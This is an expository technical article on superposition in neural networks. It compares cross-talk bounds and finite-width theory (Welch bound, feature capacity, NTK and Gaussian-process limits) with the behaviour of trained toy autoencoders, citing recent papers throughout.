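# Finite-width corrections and interference among features in superposition

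## What are superposition, interference and the infinite-width limit?

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as an image or a sentence, into a succession of vectors, one for each layer. A layer of width m produces m numbers, and these numbers locate a point in an m-dimensional activation space. Much research into what trained networks compute starts from an assumption about these points: a property of the input, for instance that a text is in French, corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, and the strength of the property corresponds to the distance travelled along that direction. A property of this kind is a feature. If x_i is the value of feature i and W_i is its direction, a layer that represents F features has the activation vector

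h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_F W_F

Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced most of this subject's vocabulary in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They concede that they have no single satisfactory definition of a feature and work with several provisional ones, but the calculations require only the formula.

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. When F is larger than m, some feature directions must overlap, and the layer holds its features in superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that language models represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and fragments of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions. They found strong superposition in the four families of open models they examined.

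Overlap has a price, which appears as soon as something tries to read a feature back. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with W_i:

W_i·h = |W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, or cross-talk, from other features whose directions are not perpendicular to W_i. Its size depends on the overlaps W_i·W_j and on how many other features are active (non-zero) on the same input. If features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active, most terms of the sum are usually zero.

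Superposition is different from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several unrelated features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show the difference with an example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features lie on perpendicular axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and a decoder can recover both values exactly. The paper therefore defines superposition by the features' directions rather than by what each neuron responds to. It also requires that a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy, so overlap that makes the features unrecoverable counts as lost information, not superposition.

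### The toy autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. The data are synthetic. Each of F features is active with probability p, in which case its value is uniform between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. A matrix W with m rows and F columns compresses the features into m dimensions, h = Wx, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

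output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a vector of adjustable offsets (biases), and ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the output and x, weighting each feature by its importance. The columns of W are the feature directions, so entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the overlap W_i·W_j.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and never benefits from superposition. It gives perpendicular directions to the m most important features and ignores the rest, no matter how sparse the data is. With the ReLU, the network does the same on dense data, but as the data becomes sparser, it begins to store extra features in superposition, starting with the less important ones.

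The reason lies in inputs where only one feature, j, is active. The readout of an inactive feature i is then (W_i·W_j)x_j, which should be zero. If the overlap W_i·W_j is negative, the ReLU sets the readout to zero and the interference causes no error. A small positive overlap does cause an error, but a negative bias can remove it while slightly shrinking the true signal. Elhage and colleagues sort the total loss by the number k of active features, weighting each group of inputs by p^k(1−p)^(F−k). As p falls, the group with one active feature comes to dominate, and the ReLU is most effective at removing interference in that group.

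### Three directions in a plane

The smallest case with nontrivial geometry has three features in two dimensions. When the features are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement is three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. Their tips form an equilateral triangle, and each pair has an inner product of −1/2. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement as a worked example. With zero bias, each feature's readout before the ReLU is its own value minus the average of the other two.

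Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value t > 0. The three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero, so the output is (t, 0, 0), which equals the input. Two dimensions can therefore carry three features without error when only one is active at a time.

When two features are active, both with value t, the readouts are t/2, t/2 and −t. The network's output correctly shows the third feature as absent but gives the other two at half strength. When all three have value t, the activation vector is t(W₁ + W₂ + W₃), which is zero because the three directions sum to zero. An empty input produces the same activation vector, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged, so the plane does not store their common level.

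Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on p. For the toy model's uniform data, a direct calculation (not a published figure) gives an expected squared error of 1/8 for each input on which exactly two features are active. At p = 0.05, the triangle's total expected error is about 0.001. Storing two features perfectly and replacing the third by its mean gives an error of about 0.016, roughly sixteen times as large. However, the triangle fails badly on the rare input where all three features are active.

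The triangle is also a favourable case because all its overlaps are negative. At most three directions in a plane can all have negative overlaps with one another. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five equally important features in two dimensions, the features formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, so the network needed negative biases to suppress the resulting noise.

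How much error a given overlap causes also depends on the decoder, so any prediction about the size of cross-talk has to specify one. Shi and colleagues put two on-or-off features in opposite directions along a single dimension. The best linear decoder accounts for exactly half of each feature's variance, no matter how sparse the features are. A ReLU decoder accounts for a fraction 1 − p/(1−p), where p is the probability that a feature is on, and this fraction approaches one as p goes to zero.

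### Networks with infinitely many neurons

The other body of theory begins with a network that nobody has trained yet. Take one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i·x)

The sum runs over the neurons, φ is the nonlinearity (ReLU, for example), and the weights a_i and w_i are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. For a fixed input x, the output is a sum of m independent random terms. The typical size of this sum grows as √m, which the prefactor cancels, and by the central limit theorem the output approaches a Gaussian as m increases. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the network converges to a Gaussian process. The covariance of this process, which is the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over the random weights, fully determines the distribution of the untrained network's outputs in this limit.

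Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, credit this argument to Radford Neal (1994) and extend it to many layers by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, also proved convergence for deep networks under broad conditions. Lee and colleagues make an observation that is directly relevant to interference. At infinite width, the outputs of an untrained network are statistically independent even though they are all computed from the same hidden neurons, because they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance.

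Training needs a second object. Suppose the network has P training examples (x_j, y_j) and follows the gradient of the squared error in very small steps. By the chain rule, its output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σ_j Θ(x, x_j) (y_j − f(x_j))

where Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of two gradients, that of f(x) and that of f(x′), both taken with respect to all the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. It measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on another. If Θ(x, x_j) is zero, then learning about x_j does nothing to x.

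The equation is exact at any width, but it is of limited use when Θ changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers widen, Θ approaches a fixed function at initialisation and stays there throughout training. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) shows why in the one-layer network above. The prefactor 1/√m appears in every gradient, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m. The kernel is an average over m neurons, each of which has hardly changed, so it hardly changes either. The output still changes by a finite amount, because each of the m neurons contributes a change of order 1/m in the same direction. With Θ fixed, the equation is linear, and one can write down the trained network's predictions without training it.

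Researchers call this lazy training because the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found in experiments that as width grows, the change in each hidden neuron vanishes but the combined size of all the changes does not. This is compatible with a fixed kernel. In a layer of m neurons, changes of order 1/√m form a vector with length of order 1, while the full activation vector has length of order √m, so the relative change still shrinks.

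Laziness depends on the scale of a model's output as well as its width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. For a network with one hidden layer of width m and an output prefactor α(m), they bound the departure from laziness by a quantity of order 1/√m + 1/(mα(m)). With α = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens. With α = 1/m, the second term stays at one, and the neurons still move by a finite amount at infinite width. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review this alternative, the mean-field limit, in which the hidden representation adapts to the data. The convolutional image networks that Chizat and colleagues tested performed worse when forced to be lazy. Laziness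 also matters for superposition, because training produces the triangle and pentagon arrangements, and a network whose hidden directions stay random will not form them.

### What a 1/m correction is, and what m counts

Real networks have finite width, so infinite-width predictions are slightly wrong. The standard remedy is to write the quantity of interest, say the variance of an output or the average test error, as a series:

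Q(m) = Q₀ + Q₁/m + Q₂/m² + …

Q₀ is the infinite-width value and Q₁/m is the first finite-width correction. Q₁ does not depend on m, so doubling the width halves the correction. The correction often comes from averaging over finitely many neurons. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the kernel of a finite layer as a random quantity whose variance shrinks as 1/m. For a layer of ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian inputs, a short calculation gives an expected value of 1/2 and a variance of 5/(4m) for the mean squared activation. A typical fluctuation is about 0.11 at a width of 100 and 0.011 at a width of 10,000. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, Roberts and Yaida (2021) build a theory of deep networks on the first correction, on the grounds that the strict limit removes the interactions between neurons and with them the ability to learn representations.

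The letter m has two meanings, which papers on these subjects do not always distinguish. In the toy autoencoder, and in what Liu and colleagues call width, m is the number of dimensions in a linear bottleneck, which features pass through without any computation. Rotating the bottleneck leaves WᵀW unchanged, and therefore the output too, so its individual coordinates have no significance. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector that its layers read from and add to, is this kind of space. In the work on Gaussian processes and the NTK, m is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. Each neuron applies a nonlinearity to its own input, so a rotation there would change the function.

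Elhage and colleagues also trained networks of the second kind to compute the absolute value of every feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious circuit uses two neurons for each feature. When inputs were sparse, the networks learned circuits that shared neurons. Cross-talk then arises in computation as well as in storage, so a result about bottlenecks need not hold for these networks.

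Superposition requires more features than dimensions (F > m), whereas infinite-width theory lets m grow while the number of inputs, outputs, layers and training examples stays fixed, so that neurons outnumber everything else. If F is fixed and the toy autoencoder is widened, the feature directions can all be perpendicular once m reaches F, and interference can vanish entirely at a finite width. Increasing the width in this way does not bring the autoencoder gradually towards a Gaussian limit.

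There is still some reason to look for a connection. Squared overlaps between crowded directions shrink roughly as 1/m, which is also the size of the first finite-width correction, and outputs that share neurons are exactly independent only when m is infinite. But the error in the triangle comes from having too few dimensions and would remain even if the weights weren't random, whereas the corrections to a wide random network come from averaging over too few random neurons. It is therefore unclear whether we can learn anything about a layer with too few dimensions from an expansion around a network with far more neurons than it needs.

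## How much interference does a given width force?

Geometry sets a minimum overlap among F directions in m dimensions, and elementary statistics then gives the size of the resulting error on a typical input. Neither step needs a theory of training. A finite-width theory of cross-talk is useful only if it improves on this baseline.

Let every feature direction W_i have length 1, and let a linear readout use a direction V_i of its own for feature i. The split into signal and cross-talk then becomes

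V_i·h = (V_i·W_i) x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (V_i·W_j) x_j

Shi and colleagues call the readout tied if V_i = W_i, as in the toy autoencoder, and untied if V_i is free. With a tied readout, cross-talk depends only on the overlaps between feature directions.

### The smallest possible overlap

We first consider random directions, with each W_j drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. If we rotate the axes so that W_i lies along the first one, the overlap W_i·W_j is the first coordinate of W_j. The squares of W_j's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal means, so the mean squared overlap is 1/m. At a width of 1,000, a typical overlap has a magnitude of about 0.03.

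A careful arrangement can do better, but there is a limit. Collect the overlaps in the matrix G = WᵀW, which has F rows and F columns. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to F. Its rank is at most m, so at most m eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to F/m, which gives F²/m. That sum also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of G, and the diagonal contributes F of it. Therefore

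Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² ≥ F²/m − F = F(F−m)/m

There are F(F−1) ordered pairs, so the mean squared overlap is at least (F−m)/(m(F−1)). The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the mean, and this gives the Welch bound:

max |W_i·W_j| ≥ √[(F−m)/(m(F−1))]

Directions that reach the minimum total form a tight frame, so WWᵀ = (F/m)I, where I is the identity matrix. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, define an equiangular tight frame as a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same absolute value. Only these frames reach the Welch bound. The triangle from the previous section is an example. Its six ordered pairs each contribute 1/4, and the total of 1.5 equals 3(3−2)/2. The regular pentagon is tight, with a total of 7.5, but not equiangular. Its largest overlap is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61 for five directions in a plane.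 As Liu and colleagues note, a real equiangular frame can have at most m(m+1)/2 directions, so an equiangular frame in a plane can have no more than the triangle's three.

The best arrangement of features has a mean squared overlap (F−m)/(F−1) times that of a random one. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this factor is 0.90, so even the best arrangement removes only a tenth of the squared overlap. The largest overlap improves far more, since a short calculation puts it near 0.18 for 10,000 random directions, six times the Welch bound of 0.03. Training therefore has little room to reduce the average squared overlap of equally long directions, although it can change which features overlap and with what sign. The sign affects a ReLU's output, as the triangle showed.

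### Sharing out the dimensions

The bound concerns the whole set of features. To describe one feature's share, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and overlaps reduce it. The capacities add up to at most m, so C_i works as the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies. It is 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 2/5 in the pentagon. In any tight frame of unit vectors it is m/F.

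Capacity also measures error. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C_i is the squared correlation between x_i and its tied readout. With 10,000 features in a tight frame of 1,000 dimensions, each readout can account for only a tenth of its feature's variance, however sparse the features are. For two opposite features on a line, the same rule limits linear decoding to half of each feature's variance.

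At a tight frame, the best untied readout has a smaller squared error than the tied one only because it scales down the output, and it is no better at telling the features apart. Suppose the features have mean zero, variance σ² and no correlations. The tied readout's total squared error is then σ²F(F−m)/m. For an untied readout, the matrix VᵀW should be as close as possible to the F×F identity, but its rank is at most m, so the error is at least σ²(F−m), which is smaller by a factor of F/m. In the example, the tied readout has an error of 9σ² per feature, the best untied readout has 0.9σ², and always answering zero would give σ². Shi and colleagues give the optimal directions, which at a tight frame reduce to V_i = (m/F)W_i. In the example, this multiplies the tied readout's output by 0.1, reducing the signal and the interference equally.

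Other arrangements do not help the average feature either. For unit directions, the best linear readout of feature i has a squared correlation with x_i of W_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W_i. This is the leverage score, which *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses to measure the space a feature occupies. Leverage scores add up to m whenever the directions span the space, so the average is m/F for every such arrangement, and improving the linear readout of one feature worsens the readout of others.

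Whether features should share dimensions depends on the data as well as the geometry. Scherlis and colleagues solved a model that computes a weighted sum of squared features with fewer squaring neurons than features. In that model, sharing is optimal only if the features' kurtosis (the fourth moment divided by the squared variance) exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. Features that are active with probability p, uniform around zero when active, and zero otherwise have a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. The threshold is specific to this loss, but it shows why overlap is less harmful when features are sparse.

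### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

Guo and colleagues trained toy autoencoders with F = 10,000 features, an average of k = 50 active at a time, and strengths uniform between 0 and 2. The next section compares the predictions of formulas of this kind with the trained losses. The size of the noise at m = 1,000 follows from the geometry alone.

The cross-talk on one feature is a sum of k terms, each of them an overlap multiplied by a strength. The overlaps average almost exactly zero, so the variances of the terms add:

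variance = k × E[v²] × (F−m)/(m(F−1)) ≈ 50 × 4/3 × 0.0009 = 0.06

Here v is the strength of an active feature, with mean 1 and variance 1/3, so E[v²] = 4/3. The cross-talk has a standard deviation of about 0.245, compared with a mean signal of 1 from an active feature. Guo and colleagues treat the cross-talk as Gaussian noise with this standard deviation.

This noise is large relative to a feature's variance but small relative to the feature's typical value when it is active. A given feature is zero on 199 inputs out of 200, so its variance is only about 0.0066. The cross-talk variance is nine times as large, which is the factor of nine from the comparison of linear readouts. But on the rare input where the feature is active, the signal is on average four times the standard deviation of the noise. A linear readout has to treat inputs the same way whether or not the feature is active, whereas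 a nonlinear one can discard everything below a threshold.

Even so, the threshold is hard to choose. With Gaussian noise and a threshold of 0.5, about 2 per cent of the inactive features would appear active, or roughly 205 false alarms on an input with 50 active features. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts false alarms to about one every four or five inputs, but half of the active features have strengths below 1.

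### How Gaussian is the noise?

The Gaussian picture needs several corrections, which depend on different quantities. The calculations below are short and are not published results, except for the formulas credited to papers.

The factor (F−m)/(F−1) lowers the variance of the noise, by 10 per cent in the example, but does not change the shape of its distribution. The minimum mean squared overlap is approximately 1/m − 1/F, so the relative correction is about m/F. Unlike the finite-width corrections of the previous section, this correction grows as the layer widens, and at m = F it cancels the leading term.

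Width affects the shape of the distribution through the fourth moment of a single overlap. According to Liu and colleagues, the squared overlap between random unit vectors at width m follows a beta distribution with mean 1/m and variance 2(m−1)/(m²(m+2)). Adding the squared mean to the variance gives a fourth moment of 3/(m(m+2)) for the overlap itself. A Gaussian with variance 1/m has a fourth moment of 3/m². The ratio of the overlap's fourth moment to the Gaussian's is m/(m+2), so at a width of 1,000 they differ by 0.2 per cent.

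Cross-talk adds up k such overlaps with random strengths. The usual measure of its departure from a Gaussian is the excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3. For a sum of k independent terms with the same distribution, it is 1/k times the excess kurtosis of one term. Strengths uniform on [0, 2] have E[v⁴] = 16/5, which is 9/5 times the square of E[v²]. With random directions and exactly k active features,

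excess kurtosis = (1/k) × [3 × (9/5) × m/(m+2) − 3] ≈ 2.4/k

For k = 50 and m = 1,000, this is 0.0478. An infinitely wide layer would raise it to 0.0480, whereas doubling the number of active features would halve it.

The 1/k term comes from differences between inputs. For a given set of strengths, cross-talk over random directions is close to Gaussian, with a variance proportional to the sum of the squared strengths. This sum varies between inputs, and a mixture of Gaussians with different variances has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The relative variance of the sum is 0.8/k, and the excess kurtosis is three times that. If each feature is active independently, as in the toy autoencoder, the number of active features varies too, and the excess kurtosis rises to about 5.4/k, or 0.11 in the example. If exactly k features are active and all have the same strength, the 1/k term disappears,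 leaving an excess kurtosis of −6/((m+2)k), about −0.0001.

The sign of the excess kurtosis depends on how the directions are arranged. In an equiangular frame, every overlap has the same size. If the signs of the overlaps behave as if random, the excess kurtosis is −1.2/k for a fixed number k of active features, so the tails are lighter than Gaussian. Guo and colleagues say that their Gaussian approximation overestimates the tail that gets through the ReLU. That would fit directions closer to equiangular than to random, though the approximation also leaves out other structure that could explain the overestimate.

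In all the cases with varied strengths, the main departure from Gaussian noise depends on how many features are active and hardly at all on width. By contrast, the outputs of the networks in the previous section become Gaussian as the layer widens. If a bottleneck widens with k fixed, its cross-talk shrinks, but the shape of the distribution settles at one that is still not Gaussian, because the central limit theorem applies here only when many features are active.

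An excess kurtosis of 0.05 has a negligible effect near the centre of the distribution but a large one far into the tail. It raises the false-alarm rate by about 1 per cent at a threshold of 0.5, and by about half at a threshold of 1, which is four standard deviations out. Decoders that suppress noise with a threshold operate in this tail, so the correction affects them much more than it affects the variance.

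The available numerical test does not settle how large the effect is in practice. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) compared a Gaussian estimate of the failure rate with 40,000 simulated inputs per setting, for 2 to 24 active features and widths from 64 to 512. The estimate matched the simulations more closely as failures became rarer. But every active feature had strength 1, and the 1/k term vanishes in that case, so the match is weak evidence that the estimate holds for features with varied strengths.

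### Which decoder, and which inputs?

The errors above are averages over inputs. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) set the stricter requirement that one linear map recover every feature to within ε on every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. This requires a very different width than recovering features on typical inputs or using a more sophisticated decoder.

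| Readout | Inputs covered | Width, up to constants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | All with k active features | k² log F suffices; k² log(F/k)/log k is necessary | Garg and colleagues |
| Tied linear map, random directions | Nearly all | k log F suffices | Vompa |
| Tied map with bias and ReLU, on-or-off features, nearly tight frame | Nearly all | k log F suffices | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
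| The same map, equiangular tight frame | All with k active features | about 4k² when F is much larger than m | Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
| Sparse optimisation | All with k active features | k log(F/k) suffices | Garg and colleagues, from compressed sensing |

The k² comes from inputs on which the cross-talk all has the same sign. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, activating the 50 features that overlap most positively with an inactive feature i, each at strength 1, raises the readout of i to about 4.6. On a typical input with 50 features at strength 1, the error is about 0.22. Keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the error below ε even in the worst case, since at most k overlaps add up. Overlaps between random directions shrink as 1/√m, so the width m has to grow as k².

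Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of directions does much better. Their proof allows untied readouts, meaning that V_i can differ from feature i's direction. Two feature directions can then be almost parallel, as long as each V_i is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. The proof therefore uses the matrix VᵀW, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most m. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. By Turán's theorem on graphs, some feature then has 2k strong interferers. At least k of them interfere with the same sign, and activating those k produces an error above ε.

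The lower bound holds only when k is small relative to F. With 10,000 features and ε = 1/2, it holds for at most seven active features, so it does not apply to the example with 50. The upper bound does apply, but it is useless there because it gives a width of about 4k² ln F/ε², or roughly 370,000 dimensions, when 10,000 would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

On typical inputs the overlaps have mixed signs and largely cancel, so k of them add up to about √(k/m) rather than k/√m. The width then only needs to grow in proportion to k, times a logarithmic factor to cover all F features at once. For a given set of active features with strengths of at most 1, Vompa shows that (2k/ε²) ln(2F/δ) random dimensions keep every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 50, ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 5,800 dimensions.

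These formulas describe how capacity grows with width better than they predict actual capacity. For on-or-off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the exact worst-case limit for equiangular tight frames. If such a frame exists for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a ReLU readout with suitable biases identifies every set of up to 17 active features. Their guarantee for random sets, with a failure probability of 1 per cent, covers an average of three or four active features in the same frame. Random sets should be easier than the worst case, and at large enough widths the guarantee covers far more active features than the worst-case limit, but at this size the constants in the proof outweigh the better growth rate.

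Sparse optimisation both covers every input and needs a width proportional only to k, up to a logarithmic factor. In its standard form, the decoder picks the feature vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced h. For suitable directions, including random ones, this recovers the features exactly. The required width scales as k log(F/k), which is about 265 in the example, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. A related method, matching pursuit, shows more clearly how a decoder can remove cross-talk. It finds the feature with the strongest readout, subtracts that feature's contribution from h, and repeats. Each subtraction also removes the feature's cross-talk from all the remaining readouts.

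The layer can therefore still hold the information even when a linear readout has cross-talk. But a neuron in the next layer applies only a linear map, a bias and one nonlinearity, so it cannot carry out these repeated subtractions. Garg and colleagues extended their lower bound to such readouts for on-or-off features, and found that the bias and nonlinearity do not significantly increase the number of features a layer can make available on every input.

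## How well do these formulas predict trained toy models?

The toy autoencoder allows a strict test because the experimenter chooses the features and knows F, k and m exactly. A theory may predict how training will arrange the feature directions, how fast the loss falls with width, or how large the loss is. Getting one of these right is only weak evidence that the theory will get the others right.

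### Small networks and their polytopes

Elhage and colleagues began with two features and one dimension. A network can store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. Each option has a closed-form loss, and the predicted solution is the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose errors on the second feature count c times as much as errors on the first, with c at most 1. With opposite directions, errors occur only when both features are active, and each output then falls short by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so the loss is (1+c)p²/6. Dropping the second feature and always outputting its mean costs c(p/3 − p²/4). A short calculation then favours opposite directions when

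p < 4c/(2 + 5c)

The threshold is 0.57 for equally important features and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The trained networks switched abruptly between the options, in the pattern the closed-form losses predict.

In a larger network, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the capacities of individual features clustered at fractions that matched geometric shapes: 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how repelling charges spread out over a sphere. The theory explained the shapes after the fact but did not predict the loss, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of the regularity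 was specific to the toy model. They also found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, provided F was much larger than m.

Making one feature different from the rest distorts these shapes. In a pentagon with p = 0.05, making one feature more frequent pushed the other four away from it. When that feature was made rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature.

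### Many identical features

Thousands of features have too many candidate arrangements to list, but a large system can be described by its statistics. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 8,192 features, all with the same importance and the same p. The encoder and decoder had separate matrices, so the readouts were untied.

Let M be the product of the decoder and encoder matrices, so that row i of M determines output i. As F grew, the diagonal entries of M approached a common value a, and the biases approached a common negative value b. With 512 features and p = 0.045, a was 1.29 and b was −0.18, and each varied by only about 0.01 between features. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise, but their sum of squares became nearly the same in every row. Each output is then

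ReLU(a(x + ν) + b)

where ν is the cross-talk, treated as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The average loss per feature is

(1−p) E[ReLU(aν + b)²] + p E[(x − ReLU(a(x + ν) + b))²]

The first term is noise that leaks through when the feature is inactive, and the second is the distortion of an active feature. A bound similar to the Welch bound fixes the smallest possible σ, and a and b then take the values that minimise the loss, so no parameter is fitted to a trained network.

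To test this account, Cowsik and colleagues built a weight matrix by hand with the smallest σ and the best a and b. Its regular pattern resembles a Persian rug and looks nothing like trained weights, but its loss was essentially the same as that of trained networks over the compression ratios they plotted. This is strong evidence because the loss itself matches, not just its rate of change. They also argue that replacing the ReLU with another elementwise function could improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

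Their check of the Gaussian assumption doesn't account for sparsity. For each row, they computed the sum of the cubed absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, divided by the 3/2 power of the sum of their squares. This ratio fell towards zero as F grew, so no small group of entries dominated. If all the entries have the same size, the ratio is about 1/√F. But only about k of the F terms are non-zero on any one input, so the ratio for the cross-talk is of order 1/√k. In their limit, p stays fixed while F grows, so k grows too and the cross-talk does become Gaussian.

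### How the loss falls with width

Liu and colleagues studied how the loss depends on the width m when features differ in frequency. They used 1,000 features, and the i-th most frequent was active with probability proportional to 1/i^α. On average, one feature was active per input, and strengths were uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. They varied m from 10 to 100 and fitted a power law, loss ∝ 1/m^γ, to the final loss.

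Weight decay controlled the degree of superposition in the toy models. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every feature direction slightly at each training step, and when it was strong, the networks represented only about m features. With negative weight decay, which pulls each direction towards length 1, the networks represented nearly all the features.

With little superposition, the loss comes from the missing features. Each contributes about (4/3)p_i, because 4/3 is the mean squared strength. The sum of these terms closely matched the losses of trained networks. If a network keeps exactly the m most frequent features and α is above 1, the sum falls as 1/m^(α−1), and the measured exponents were close to α − 1.

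With strong superposition, the exponent was close to 1 when the feature frequencies were fairly even, because the loss depends on squared overlaps, which scale as 1/m. This explanation does not require Gaussian cross-talk, which would be a poor approximation with an average of one active feature.

For steeply falling frequencies, the exponent rose to about 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues conjecture an explanation. About m²/2 features, the limit for an equiangular frame, can have nearly equal, small overlaps. If these are the most frequent features and cause negligible loss, the remaining features contribute a loss proportional to the sum of p_i over i > m²/2, which scales as 1/m^(2(α−1)).

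The measured exponents agree with the formula 2(α − 1), but the argument for it cannot hold over the whole range of widths. With F = 1,000 features, m²/2 exceeds F once m reaches 45, and the sum then has no terms. The fit includes widths up to 100. The formula therefore works better as a summary of the measurements than as an explanation, and Liu and colleagues say that the real arrangement is more complicated than their conjecture.

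### Representing or dropping a feature

Cowsik and colleagues assumed that a network treats identical features identically, but Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks with tied readouts do not. They trained their autoencoders with F = 10,000 and k = 50 for 30,000 steps on fresh data in which every feature was equally frequent. At small widths, the feature directions split into a group with lengths of order 1 and a group with lengths near zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature. The critical width, m*, is the smallest width at which this happens.

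To predict m*, Guo and colleagues suppose that r features have directions of equal length and the other F − r have none. A dropped feature costs its variance, about 0.0066. A represented feature suffers the Gaussian cross-talk of the previous section, but from r features instead of F:

σ² = k (r/F) E[v²] (r−m)/(m(r−1))

Here E[v²] is again the mean squared strength of an active feature, and the factor r/F appears because only represented features cause cross-talk. The theory uses the length and bias that minimise the loss for each r, and then the r between m and F that gives the lowest loss.

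When the noise is weak, the calculation can be done by hand. Set the bias to −β noise standard deviations. An inactive feature then causes an error only when its noise exceeds β standard deviations, and the expected squared error falls roughly as σ²e^(−β²/2). An active feature loses part of its signal to the bias. Lengthening the direction compensates for some of this, and with strengths uniform between 0 and 2 the remaining squared error is σ²(1 + β²/4). Active features are rare, so this second cost has a weight of only p = k/F. The two costs balance when e^(−β²/2) is about as small as p, which gives β² ≈ 2 ln(F/k). Substituting this value and keeping the largest term gives

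loss per feature ≈ (2/3) (k²/(mF)) ln(F/k)

Where the loss grows as k², one factor of k comes from how often a feature is active and the other from the variance of the noise. Well below the critical width, nearly all the loss comes from dropped features. The loss there is about (4/3)k/F, so it grows linearly with k and barely depends on the width. The trained networks showed this change from linear to quadratic growth.

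Equating the costs of representing and dropping a feature gives a width of (k/2) ln(F/k). The critical width is twice this, because each additional feature also increases the noise on all the others:

m* ≈ k ln(F/k)

When m is below m*, the formula predicts that the network represents r = F m/m* features, in direct proportion to m. This agrees with the doubling that Elhage and colleagues observed. The network still uses superposition when it represents only some of the features, since r always exceeds m. Placing one more feature opposite an existing one causes errors only when both are active, so it adds a term of order p² to the loss while removing one of order p.

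### The prediction at 10,000 features

For F = 10,000 and k = 50, the formula gives m* = 50 ln 200, or about 265. By Guo and colleagues' criterion, their trained networks fully represent the features from a width of 350. Most of this gap comes from simplifications in the hand calculation, not from the Gaussian assumption. Minimising the Gaussian loss numerically, while allowing for the varying number of active features, raises the estimate to about 350 (this figure comes from a short calculation and is unpublished). The simplified theory requires ln(F/k) to be large, and here it is only 5.3.

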